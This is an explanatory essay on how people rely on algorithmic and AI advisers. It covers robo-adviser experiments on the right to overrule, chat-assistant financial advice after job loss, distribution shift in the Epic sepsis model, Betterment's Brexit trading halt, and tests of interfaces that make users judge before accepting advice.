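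A robo-adviser can carry out each recommendation only if the client accepts it, carry it out unless the client objects, or carry it out with no right to object. If a client doesn't log in, the recommendation is not carried out under the first design but is under the other two.

| Arrangement | Good recommendation, inactive client | Bad recommendation, inactive client |
|---|---|---|
| Client must accept | The client misses the benefit | The old portfolio stays in place |
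| Automatic, client may overrule | The client gets the benefit | The mistake goes through |
| Automatic, client may not overrule | The client gets the benefit | The mistake goes through, and an active client couldn't have stopped it either |

*On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) compared the first two arrangements with having no algorithm. The researchers recruited 1,000 people in the UK, 742 of whom went on to invest £50 of experimental money over ten weeks. They drew 100 of these investors at random and paid them the final value of their portfolios. The algorithm's advice depended on how much risk each person had accepted in an earlier choice between lotteries.

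The investments were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best strategy. Asset A stood in for cash and lost 10% every week. Each week one of three equally likely states occurred. Asset B returned 2.8 times the stake in the first state and a tenth of it in the other two. Asset C had the same returns, except that its good state was the second, so holding equal amounts of B and C reduced the risk. Asset D returned 1.2 times the stake in the first two states and 0.36 times in the third, so it beat each of the other assets in two states out of three. But a mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C returned 1.23 times the stake in the first two states and 0.42 times in the third. This mix beat D in every state, so nobody should have bought D.

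| Result | No algorithm | Advice only | Automatic, could overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustments that improved the portfolio, share of weeks | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Money in asset D | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Investors with everything in asset A in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Average loss compared with the best strategy | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The last row uses certainty equivalents, the guaranteed sums that investors would value as highly as their risky portfolios, given their attitudes to risk. By this measure, advice alone was worth £4.63 to the average investor, and carrying it out automatically was worth another £2.82. Many investors who received advice evidently failed to follow it because they didn't get round to it, not because they objected to it.

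These gains depend on what the researchers considered each investor's best portfolio, which they inferred from one choice among five lotteries. An investor who made that choice carelessly, or who wanted less risk by week six, could have rejected the recommendation for good reason, but this would still have counted as a mistake. From the fourth week, the most cautious investors also lost very little by moving everything into asset A, because the algorithm recommended that they keep 93% of their money there.

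Investors with automatic execution still looked at their accounts. In the last week, 56% of them visited the platform, compared with 42% of investors with advice only and 36% of those with no algorithm. About two-thirds of the visitors with automatic execution were checking their portfolio or confirming the algorithm's decision, and the rest wanted to change it. However, a visit is weak evidence of a careful check. The algorithm never gave bad advice by the researchers' standard, so nobody knows whether these investors would have stopped a mistake or confirmed it.

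### What the right to overrule costs

Investors with automatic execution lost an average of £2.55, or about 5% of their starting money, and would have lost nothing if they had never overruled the algorithm. They strayed further from the recommendation after weeks in which every risky asset had lost money, and when asset D was available. One investor emailed the researchers to say that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices".

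The experiment can't show whether the right to overrule an algorithm attracts customers, because everyone who had an algorithm could overrule it. (The paper calls its automatic version "hard", but Gaudeul and Giannetti use that word for algorithms that users could not overrule.) Offering an algorithm did not increase sign-ups. About 80% of people signed up in each group, including the group that had not been told about one.

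The Pisa experiment did vary whether people could overrule the algorithm. Gaudeul and Giannetti scored each person's trading from −1 (always doing the opposite of the best strategy) to +1 (always following it). The table gives scores for people who had the algorithm in the first week. People who traded alone that week scored 0.02.

| Algorithm | Could users overrule it? | Trading score | Chose it for the third week |
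|---|---|---|---|
| Active | No | 0.55 | 39.6% |
| Active | Yes | 0.32 | 43.4% |
| Blocked trading | No | 0.13 | 27.4% |
| Blocked trading | Yes | 0.17 | 37.0% |

Participants overruled 22% of the active algorithm's decisions. The improvement over trading alone was 44% smaller for those who could overrule it than for those who couldn't. Participants overruled only 12% of decisions by the version that blocked trading, although it was the worse of the two. An ideal trader would have overruled that version more often than the active one.

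A company that wants to help as many people as possible has to weigh how many adopt an algorithm against how much it helps each of them. Multiplying the adoption rate by the improvement in the score gives about 0.21 for the active algorithm without a right to overrule and 0.13 with it. The version with the right would need an adoption rate of about 70% to match the version without it. But with the algorithm that blocked trading, the right to overrule did no measurable harm to the score, so any extra adoption was a gain. This calculation assumes that people who choose an algorithm overrule it as often as people required to use it, but they may well overrule it less.

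It is also uncertain how much the right to overrule raised adoption. Across both versions, 40% of participants chose an algorithm that they could overrule and 33% chose one that they couldn't. In a simple comparison, this seven-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points. Gaudeul and Giannetti did find a significant effect in their regressions, of about 11 points among people who had used the algorithm in the week before they chose. A real effect is also more plausible because Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people rely more on an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts slightly.

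The score measures the quality of decisions rather than profit. *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2021), an earlier paper that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants earned more in the week with an algorithm than in the week without one. Overruling a better strategy should reduce earnings on average, but when the algorithm is right 55% of the time, many individuals will overrule it and earn more than if they had followed it.

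Both experiments are biased against overruling, because their best algorithms had all the relevant information, whereas a real client may know something that the service doesn't. The customer from the first section who plans to buy a house next year is right to reject a portfolio of mostly shares. If the service didn't let her overrule it, she could only change her answers or close the account. Allowing only small changes would limit the losses of clients who overrule the service because of a feeling about the market, but it would also stop the house buyer from making the large change she needs.

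### Who gains from a robo-adviser

Diversification is probably the most dependable benefit of a robo-adviser, because it does not require anyone to predict the market. Suppose the yearly return on a single share typically varies by 40 percentage points, and the correlation between any two shares is 0.25. The return on a portfolio of n such shares, in equal amounts, then typically varies by

40 × √(1/n + 0.25 × (1 − 1/n)).

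This gives 28 points for three shares and 20 for a hundred. If all the shares have the same expected return, an investor who holds shares in only three companies is taking about 40% more risk than necessary without a higher expected return.

Field studies that Lambrecht and colleagues summarize suggest that robo-advisers reduce this risk. Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus found that after joining, customers held more low-cost index funds and fewer individual shares and actively managed funds. Benjamin Loos and others also found that customers diversified better and favored companies from their own country less. However, customers in that study took more risk and bought more often, which may not have been good for them.

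People who sign up for a robo-adviser may already have been planning to improve their finances, so a simple before-and-after comparison can exaggerate its effect. Two studies reduce this problem by using comparison groups. Michael Reher and Stanislav Sokolinski studied what happened when a bank lowered the minimum balance for its robo-adviser. More middle-class investors joined, and their portfolios became more diversified and had higher expected returns than those of a comparison group. Milo Bianchi and Marie Brière compared employees in a French savings plan who adopted a robo-adviser with colleagues who had shown interest but not signed up. The adopters rebalanced more and earned higher returns. Those colleagues may still have differed from the adopters, so the bank study is stronger evidence that the robo-adviser itself caused the improvement.

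The people who most need this help do not always accept it. In Pisa, about 33% of the half of participants more prone to the disposition effect chose the algorithm, compared with about 40% of the less prone half. A 2012 study by Utpal Bhattacharya and others found that a bank's portfolio advice had no significant effect on its customers overall but helped those who followed it.

Participants in Ontario also passed up part of the benefit of sound advice. The firm suggested keeping 5% in cash, which earned no interest in the experiment. Balanced investors kept 19%, only slightly less than the 22% that similar people kept without advice, leaving $2,800 more in cash than the firm recommended. Some may have wanted an emergency fund, which would be a good reason to hold cash, but the researchers did not ask.

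### Acting on a chat assistant's advice

About a third of the people in the Ontario study had used an AI application such as ChatGPT in the previous year, and 29% of those users had used one for financial information or advice. More than 90% of these people said they had used the answers in financial decisions to at least a moderate extent. JD Power's figure for Canadians who acted on AI's financial advice was lower, at 73%, but both surveys suggest that people who ask an AI assistant about money usually use the answer. Neither survey can show whether they would have made the same decisions without it.

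The experiments in Canada, Japan, Italy and the UK tested fixed forecasts, portfolios and trading rules, so their results may not apply to conversations with a chat assistant. Users can ask an assistant to explain a recommendation, which gives them a chance to find a mistake, but the explanation can make a bad recommendation sound reasonable. The assistant may also lack a fact it needs, as in Harrison's test, or handle some topics poorly, such as what to do after a job loss.

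Researchers could adapt the Ontario design to chat assistants by having conservative investors talk to an assistant that recommends 75% in shares, then comparing their choices with those of people who got sound advice or none. If they varied the assistant's manner separately from its advice, they could also test whether people are more likely to follow bad advice from a friendly assistant than from a blunt one.

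Surveys that ask people whether AI advice has lost them money are a poor measure of the quality of that advice. Suppose 1,000 people put their savings in a diversified share fund on an assistant's advice, and the market falls 10% the next month. All of them could truthfully report a loss, although the advice may have been sound for anyone investing for 30 years. If an assistant persuades a 25-year-old to keep her pension in cash, she may lose far more over her lifetime and never report it, because her balance doesn't fall. The answers also depend on whom people blame, and someone who ignored half of the advice may still blame the assistant. If the company that commissions such a survey sells access to human experts, it has a commercial interest in a high figure. The result is then better treated as a count of complaints, and how reliable it is even as a count depends on the exact question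 and how the company recruited respondents.

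## How AI advisers fail under unusual conditions

Developers measure an AI adviser's accuracy on past cases, so the figure may not hold for new ones. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a paper on content moderation, notes that systems often perform worse under distribution shift, when the cases they handle differ from the cases they learned from. The table shows what can change, with the researchers' terms in brackets.

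| What changes | In medicine | In finance |
|---|---|---|
| The cases (covariate shift) | Developers train a tool on adults' chest X-rays, and a hospital uses it on children. | A robo-adviser's questionnaire suits people with monthly salaries, and a farmer who sells one harvest a year fills it in. |
| The base rate, or how common the outcome is (label shift) | A tool moves from a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, to a screening programme, where 1% do. | Developers build a tool that flags risky company bonds in years when 1% of companies default. In a recession, 5% do. |
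| The relation between signs and outcome (concept shift) | A tool treats antibiotics as a sign of infection. The hospital then starts giving them to every surgical patient as a precaution. | A portfolio relies on bonds to rise when shares fall. Then inflation jumps, and both fall. |

One event can change several of the conditions an AI tool was built for at once. In early 2020, hospitals began to see patients with COVID-19, which the developers of existing tools had not known about. Viral pneumonia became much more common, and the same cloudy patches on a chest scan now pointed to a different cause.

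The remedy depends on what has changed. If a disease has become more or less common, a hospital can correct the AI's estimates with simple arithmetic. If the relationship between signs and disease has changed, the developers need new data. Cases unlike any in the training data are usually best left to a person, but somebody has to notice them first.

### The same tool and a rarer disease

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the patients who have a disease, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of those who don't. The table shows how its results for 1,000 patients change as the disease becomes rarer or more common.

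| | 1% ill | 10% ill | 30% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 9 | 90 | 270 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 99 | 90 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 50% | 79% |
| Ill patients cleared | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Share of cleared patients who are ill | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.5% |

If an AI adviser has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. When 10% of patients are ill, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a 50% probability of disease. When 1% are ill, it raises them from 1:99 to 1:11, a probability of about 8%.

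The tool is right about 90% of patients in all three columns, so a hospital that tracked only its accuracy would see no change. But a doctor who had learned in the clinic to trust half of the flags would trust far too many in the screening programme. When the disease becomes more common, as in an epidemic, the tool's all-clears become less reliable. The share of cleared patients who are ill is almost four times as high at a base rate of 30% as at 10%, so a doctor who never rechecks these patients will make more omission errors than before.

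Doctors could adjust for this by considering base rates, but people tend to give them too little weight (base-rate neglect). In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), 46 online participants classified three diseases with help from an AI system trained on either balanced or unbalanced numbers of cases of each disease. When the training data was unbalanced, participants were worse at matching their reliance to the AI's reliability, and this problem and base-rate neglect reinforced each other. The sample is small, so the experiment is better evidence that the two problems interact than of how much harm they do together.

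### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a medical adviser that did worse at new sites is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

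Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and got 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Outside results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Doctors at the best and worst sites had the same product, and they could not have told from a score on the screen which kind of site they worked at.

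*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap between Epic's results and the outside ones. The model used antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model had partly learned to detect their suspicions, and hospitals differ in how early doctors act on them. Developers had also compared the model's predictions with something other than a clinical definition of sepsis, so some of the gap may come from differences in what counted as sepsis instead of distribution shift.

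In 2022 Epic released a second version, which lets each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Depending on the site, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and the second had 0.82 to 0.92. This time the outside results were close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Local tuning is a plausible explanation, but Epic had also switched to a different kind of model, and the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

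The sites still differed a great deal. For the table, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the second version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False alarms among visits without sepsis | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Score that triggered an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 29 |
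| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 35 |

Michigan's alerts were less reliable than MetroHealth's because the model raised false alarms four times as often at Michigan. If only base rates had differed, MetroHealth's alerts would have been the least reliable. With Michigan's false-alarm rate, only about 6% of MetroHealth's flags would have been right. The last column shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer cases, and its doctors might have taken the drop in alerts as good news.

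When three-quarters or more of the flags are false, doctors also have good reason to start ignoring them, which leads to under-reliance. The burden on staff is heavier than it appears in the table because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues counted each score separately, checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, and found that staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one true case.

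In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The new results also do not show how long the tuning lasts. The researchers collected their data straight after each site switched, over two months at Emory and about 17 in Oregon.

Other tools have shown smaller or larger drops in performance outside their original tests. Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions had an AUROC of 0.73 in the company's own test and 0.70 across five outside studies. The performance of the X-ray tool in Rainey and colleagues' study dropped much more between the laboratory and the hospital.

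### When shares and bonds fall together

A robo-adviser's portfolio depends on estimates of how much shares and bonds vary and how closely they move together. The usual measure of variation is volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. Suppose a portfolio holds 60% shares with a volatility of 16% and 40% bonds with a volatility of 6%. If ρ is the correlation between them, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

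√((0.6 × 16)² + (0.4 × 6)² + 2ρ × (0.6 × 16) × (0.4 × 6)).

| Conditions | Portfolio volatility |
|---|---|
| Correlation of −0.3 | 9.2% |
| Correlation of +0.6 | 11.2% |
| Correlation of −0.3, both volatilities doubled | 18.3% |
| Correlation of +0.6, both volatilities doubled | 22.4% |

Most of the increase comes from the doubled volatilities. With the original volatilities, even a perfect correlation would raise the portfolio's volatility only from 9.2% to 12%, because most of its risk comes from shares. The correlation matters more to cautious customers, who rely more heavily on bonds behaving as they did in the past. With 30% in shares and 70% in bonds, the change from −0.3 to +0.6 raises volatility from 5.3% to 8.1%, or by about half, compared with about a fifth for the 60/40 portfolio.

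In 2022, inflation rose, central banks raised interest rates quickly, and share and bond prices fell together. Including dividends and interest, the S&P 500 index of US shares lost about 18% and Bloomberg's broad index of US bonds lost about 13%, so a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds lost about 16%.

Suppose the robo-adviser expected shares to return 7% a year and bonds 3%, with normally distributed returns. A year this bad or worse should then occur about once in 100 years if the portfolio's volatility is 9.2%, once in 36 years if it is 11.2%, and once in six years if it is 22.4%. The fall in bonds was more surprising than the fall in shares. On these assumptions, shares should do that badly about once in 17 years, but a loss of 13% or more on bonds with a volatility of 6% should occur less than once in 250 years. One year can't establish a new correlation, since two unrelated investments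 can both have a bad year, but it is enough to cast doubt on the old estimate of how risky bonds are.

The portfolio may still have been right for someone investing for 30 years. But the risk estimate would be wrong, and the error would matter most to a customer who took "once in a century" literally and put next year's house deposit into the account.

### Advice after a job loss

Unusual conditions can also be limited to one person's life. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested what a chat assistant recommends as circumstances change over a lifetime. The first section described its results on job loss. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 US adults and kept 952 responses. Each person wrote three prompts, which described their finances, asked how much to spend in the coming year and asked how to invest.

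The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they took the following steps:

1. They drew the prompts of a real respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
2. They sent the prompts to GPT-5.2, which answered in no more than 200 words.
3. They used a smaller model to turn the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and four kinds of investment.
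4. They drew random events, such as a pay rise, a job loss or a fall in the market, and updated the person's income and savings for the next year.

GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier years. The researchers used an economic model as their standard for good advice. It describes someone who plans over a whole lifetime and prefers steady spending to large swings between years.

Most of the advice was sound by this standard, and better than what the respondents were doing. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Following GPT-5.2's advice would have led more than 99% of people to own shares at some point, mostly through diversified funds, and almost everyone would have built up substantial savings by age 30. The recommended proportion in shares averaged about 65% and fell after age 45.

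GPT-5.2's advice was much worse after a job loss. When income fell by about half, it recommended cutting spending by about half too, even for people with plenty of savings. In the economic model, spending hardly fell. For example, someone whose income drops from $4,000 to $2,000 a month and who has $20,000 in the bank could keep spending $4,000 a month for ten months. The assistant would in effect have her live on $2,000 a month from the start. Some caution is reasonable, since she doesn't know how long she will be out of work, but savings are meant to cover periods like this.

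To find out how much of this was due to the prompts, the researchers replaced them with their own. In it, they listed the person's income, account balances and employment status, stated what to assume about taxes and investment returns, and asked for professional advice based on life-cycle planning. Spending then fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, so the respondents' prompts had caused part of the problem. Only 34% of respondents gave a dollar amount when describing their finances. The simulation could replace only figures that a prompt contained, so if a respondent had not mentioned savings, GPT-5.2 received no information about the simulated person's savings.

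Still, a human planner whose client had just lost her job would ask about her savings before telling her to halve her spending. In the experiment, GPT-5.2 had to answer in a single reply and could not ask questions first. If it also failed to ask in a real conversation, some of the apparent fault in the prompts could lie with the assistant. The researchers' prompt also changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether the account balances or the instruction to act as a professional made the difference.

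The assistant's other weakness was that it let portfolios drift, with both the basic and the better prompts. When market movements changed the proportion in shares by five percentage points, GPT-5.2's advice left the next year's proportion about five points from its original level. Real investors in an earlier study by Laurent Calvet and others undid half of the drift, which implies a change of about 2.5 points.

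If a saver doesn't rebalance during a boom, shares become a larger part of her portfolio, and a crash afterwards costs her more. Suppose she starts with 60% in shares and adds no new money, and shares gain 20% a year for three years while bonds stay flat. She now has 72% in shares, and a 30% fall in share prices would cost her 21.6% of her savings instead of 18%.

Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 usually advised people on where to put new savings without suggesting changes to their existing investments. That would be a fault in the model, although the 200-word limit may have contributed by leaving no room for a reminder to rebalance.

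The researchers could separate the two sources more cleanly for gender. Following the advice GPT-5.2 gave in response to women's prompts led to about $60,000, or 4%, less wealth at 60 than following the advice it gave in response to men's, mainly because it recommended fewer shares. The researchers then randomly added statements such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't mention gender. About a third of the difference in recommended shares came from these statements and two-thirds from what men and women wrote. Choukhmane says in Vereckey's MIT Sloan article, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that the statements' effect could reflect either bias or reasonable guesses about how men's and women's circumstances differ.

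Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, gave similar results, including after a job loss, so the faults aren't limited to one company's product. But the simulation assumed that people followed every recommendation, so it tested the adviser's mistakes rather than over-reliance. Real people told to halve their spending might ignore the advice because they have rent to pay.

### A robo-adviser that stopped trading

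Customers of an automated service may also be unable to act during a crisis, even if they doubt its advice. On 24 June 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the US robo-adviser Betterment, which managed $4.8 billion, suspended all trading from 9:30 until noon. According to Reuters' *Robo adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the company did this to protect investors from the higher cost of trading in a volatile market, and clients did not know about the halt.

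Betterment's client agreement allowed it to suspend trading without notice. When it did so after the Brexit vote, it told the financial advisers who used its platform but not its retail customers, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016). Three competitors, SigFig, FutureAdvisor and Wealthfront, left their services running. SigFig's chief executive argued that a service should stop only when trades aren't being executed properly, and he said there was no such problem that Friday.

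People at Betterment made this decision, so it was not a software failure. CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) reports that some investment professionals called it impulsive and paternalistic, while others called it prudent. It was probably prudent for most customers, because a delay of two and a half hours matters little to someone saving for retirement. The delay may also have stopped a few people from selling in a panic, which would have been under-reliance on a sound portfolio. Betterment's choice not to tell customers is harder to defend. Customers who needed cash that morning could have used other savings if they had known. Those who thought they could always step in were mistaken, since the service limited their ability to overrule the algorithm on the day they were most likely to want to.

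### Why users can help least when the adviser fails

Users ought to check an AI adviser more if it gets worse, but this is difficult. They have seen few errors and may have stopped looking for them. Cases the adviser handles badly are often new to the user as well, and a crisis leaves less time to think.

Unusual conditions can make an AI adviser wrong more often and its errors harder to catch, and these effects multiply. Suppose a doctor sees 200 patients in a normal week with a tool that is wrong about 1% of them. He has time to check every result and catches 40% of the errors, so on average 1.2 of the 2 errors go uncaught. In an epidemic he sees 400 patients and the tool is wrong about 10% of them. He has time to check only a quarter of the results, and because the disease is new to him he catches only 20% of the errors he checks. The tool makes 40 errors, 20 times as many as in a normal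 week, and 38 go uncaught, about 32 times as many.

Users of the same system can also all receive the same wrong advice at once. Suppose a robo-adviser has 1,000 customers and each has a 1% chance of a bad recommendation in any month. If the errors are independent, about ten customers get bad advice each month. If the errors come from one shared assumption, such as how bonds will behave, all 1,000 customers get bad advice in the same month, about once every 100 months. The average is the same, but independent errors produce regular complaints that the company can learn from, while shared errors produce none until every customer has received bad advice.

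Shared errors also make a second opinion from the same system useless. A customer may feel reassured when a friend with an account at the same company reports getting the same recommendation. If the recommendation is to sell, thousands of accounts selling the same fund on the same day could push down the price each one gets.

One advantage of a shared error is that it is easier to catch and correct. If each of 1,000 customers has a 1% chance of noticing it, at least one almost certainly will. The company can then correct it for everyone at once, which it couldn't do with 1,000 unrelated mistakes. But this helps the other customers only if the one who notices tells the company, the company believes her, and the others haven't yet acted on the advice.

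An AI product doesn't always fail everywhere at once. Epic's first sepsis model worked reasonably well at some hospitals but was close to useless at others. This unevenness protected some patients, but it also meant that a good report from one hospital was poor evidence that the model would work at another.

### Experiments on reliance under distribution shift

In the earlier 1,000-case example, checking became worthwhile when the adviser's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, assuming the user still caught 40% of its errors. Experiments give some reason to doubt that assumption. Chiang and Yin's *You’d Better Stop!* examines how people rely on machine learning models when the cases change. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, which calls the result surprising, people relied more on the AI for cases unlike its training data, where it performed worse.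 This is less surprising if those cases were also harder for people, since someone who has no idea of the answer will tend to accept the AI's.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports randomized experiments by Liu, Lai and Tan on three prediction tasks, including predicting whether defendants would reoffend and guessing people's professions. Results differed clearly between familiar and unfamiliar cases. The researchers suggested that people working with AI have a better chance of outperforming both the AI and people alone on unfamiliar cases, because the AI does worse on them. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful but improved decisions little, and may have reinforced people's own biases.

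This finding and Chiang and Yin's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose the user in the 1,000-case example relies more on the adviser when its accuracy falls to 60%, and now catches only 20% of its errors instead of 40%. If she still wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers, she ends with 650 correct decisions, 50 more than the adviser alone. With a 90% accurate adviser, a user with the same habits would get 875 right, 25 fewer than the adviser alone. People can therefore catch a smaller share of errors on unfamiliar cases and still improve more on the adviser's results, because it makes more errors for them to correct. Researchers who report only whether people beat the AI will miss the increase in over-reliance.

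*Warnings and Endorsements*, a more recent set of experiments, tested people who saw familiar and unfamiliar cases mixed together, as most users do. Participants could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. They made similar-sized adjustments on typical cases and on outliers, the cases unlike the training data, although the outliers called for larger ones. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind of case.

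This habit can produce opposite errors. In an invented example, an AI's estimates are typically $1,000 too low for ordinary houses and $20,000 too low for unusual ones. Someone who adds $8,000 to every estimate makes the ordinary ones $7,000 too high, which is under-reliance, and leaves the unusual ones $12,000 too low, which is over-reliance. Participants who saw only one kind of case did much better, so the difficulty seems to be telling the two kinds apart rather than deciding how much to adjust.

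Telling participants which cases were outliers reduced their distance from the best prediction by 35%, and telling them which cases were typical reduced it by 28%. Telling them both reduced it by 49%. If the 49% reduction applied to the errors in the first experiment, people facing mixed cases would still be 24% to 41% further off than people who saw only one kind of case.

People may learn to recognise cases that are unfamiliar to an AI system, but probably not in every kind of data. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants saw health models' results with or without a score for how closely the input resembled the training data. They were more willing to make a medical decision on a positive result when the score was high and less willing when it was low. The experiment measured willingness to decide, and relying on the score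 is sensible only if the score is reliable. Participants also learned to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, best with images and worst with recordings of movement. A blurred photograph looks wrong to almost anyone, but a row of blood results or a completed investment questionnaire looks much the same whether or not the system has handled one like it.

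## Interfaces that make users judge before they accept

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users reason about a case before they can accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may work through a checklist, pause before they settle on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Five features of AI advisers are meant to work similarly.

| Feature | What the user sees | Mental step | How it fails |
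|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | An empty answer box, and no advice until the user fills it in | Forming an answer of one's own | The user types anything to get past the box, or clings to a wrong first answer |
| Delayed advice | The case alone for, say, 30 seconds | Starting to think about the case | The user looks at a phone until the advice appears |
| Advice on request | A button that reveals the recommendation | Deciding whether one needs help | The user clicks at once on every case, or never clicks |
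| Reason or alternative | A question such as "What else could explain this?" | Testing the recommendation against the facts | The user picks the first reason on a list, or writes a justification for accepting |
| Confirmation | Buttons marked "Confirm" and "Change" | Reconsidering before acting | The user clicks "Confirm" out of habit |

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests treating these steps as changes to the time and effort that checking takes. For example, a user who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses no extra time by thinking about the case during the delay, so checking may become worthwhile when it wasn't before.

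### An early test of three forcing steps

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the first three features with 199 online participants and photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI named an ingredient and suggested four substitutes. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the right ingredient and named one with little carbohydrate.

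Each participant used two randomly chosen designs. In one design, participants worked without AI. In two others, they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence percentage when the AI was uncertain. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

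The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The second row is an estimate based on the rows around it and the fact that the AI was right three-quarters of the time.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With a forcing step, participants accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, down from 64%. But their overall results hardly changed, because in every 100 questions, the forcing steps helped them correct about five more errors and led them to miss about four right answers that the AI had offered.

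Over-reliance can't explain why participants did worse than the AI alone, though Buçinca and colleagues partly blame it. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time, as often as the AI did. In every 100 questions, participants with a forcing step corrected about 7 of the AI's 25 errors but missed the right ingredient in about 25 of the 75 questions where the AI had named it. Guo and colleagues pointed out the same contradiction in other experiments. Participants in Buçinca's experiment would have gained most from an interface that helped them accept more good advice.

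Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They also said they trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use them often, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

The forcing steps seemed to help most among people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, participants in the upper half on this trait made the best complete swap 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without it. In the lower half, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference too small to be reliable. But both halves improved about equally at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the unequal benefit may be limited to the harder part of the task. The upper half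 also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the lower half had no clear preference.

The results did not differ significantly among the three forcing steps, so the experiment can't show which one to use. The researchers also excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Such exclusions are normal in online experiments, but those people are probably the most likely to click through a forcing step without thinking, and a real product would have to work for them too.

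### Does it matter who answers first?

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of judging first on its own. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave an assessment that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgement, then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed their judgement. The other half saw the assessment before giving their own judgement.

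In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment. This difference measures the harm done by the error, not a benefit of judging first, because the first group had not yet seen the error. After they saw it, the share who were right fell to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% in the other group when they confirmed or changed the assessment. This nine-point advantage for judging first has a margin of error of about 16 points.

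Few participants accepted the wrong assessment outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 did, but another 32 ended up at "medium", which agreed with neither the witnesses nor the AI. Counting only full acceptance would have missed most of the harm to participants' judgments.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI's assessment was wrong in three of them. The statements pointed more clearly to guilt or innocence than in the first experiment. Even so, only 31.3% of those who judged first made the right decision in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who saw its assessment first.

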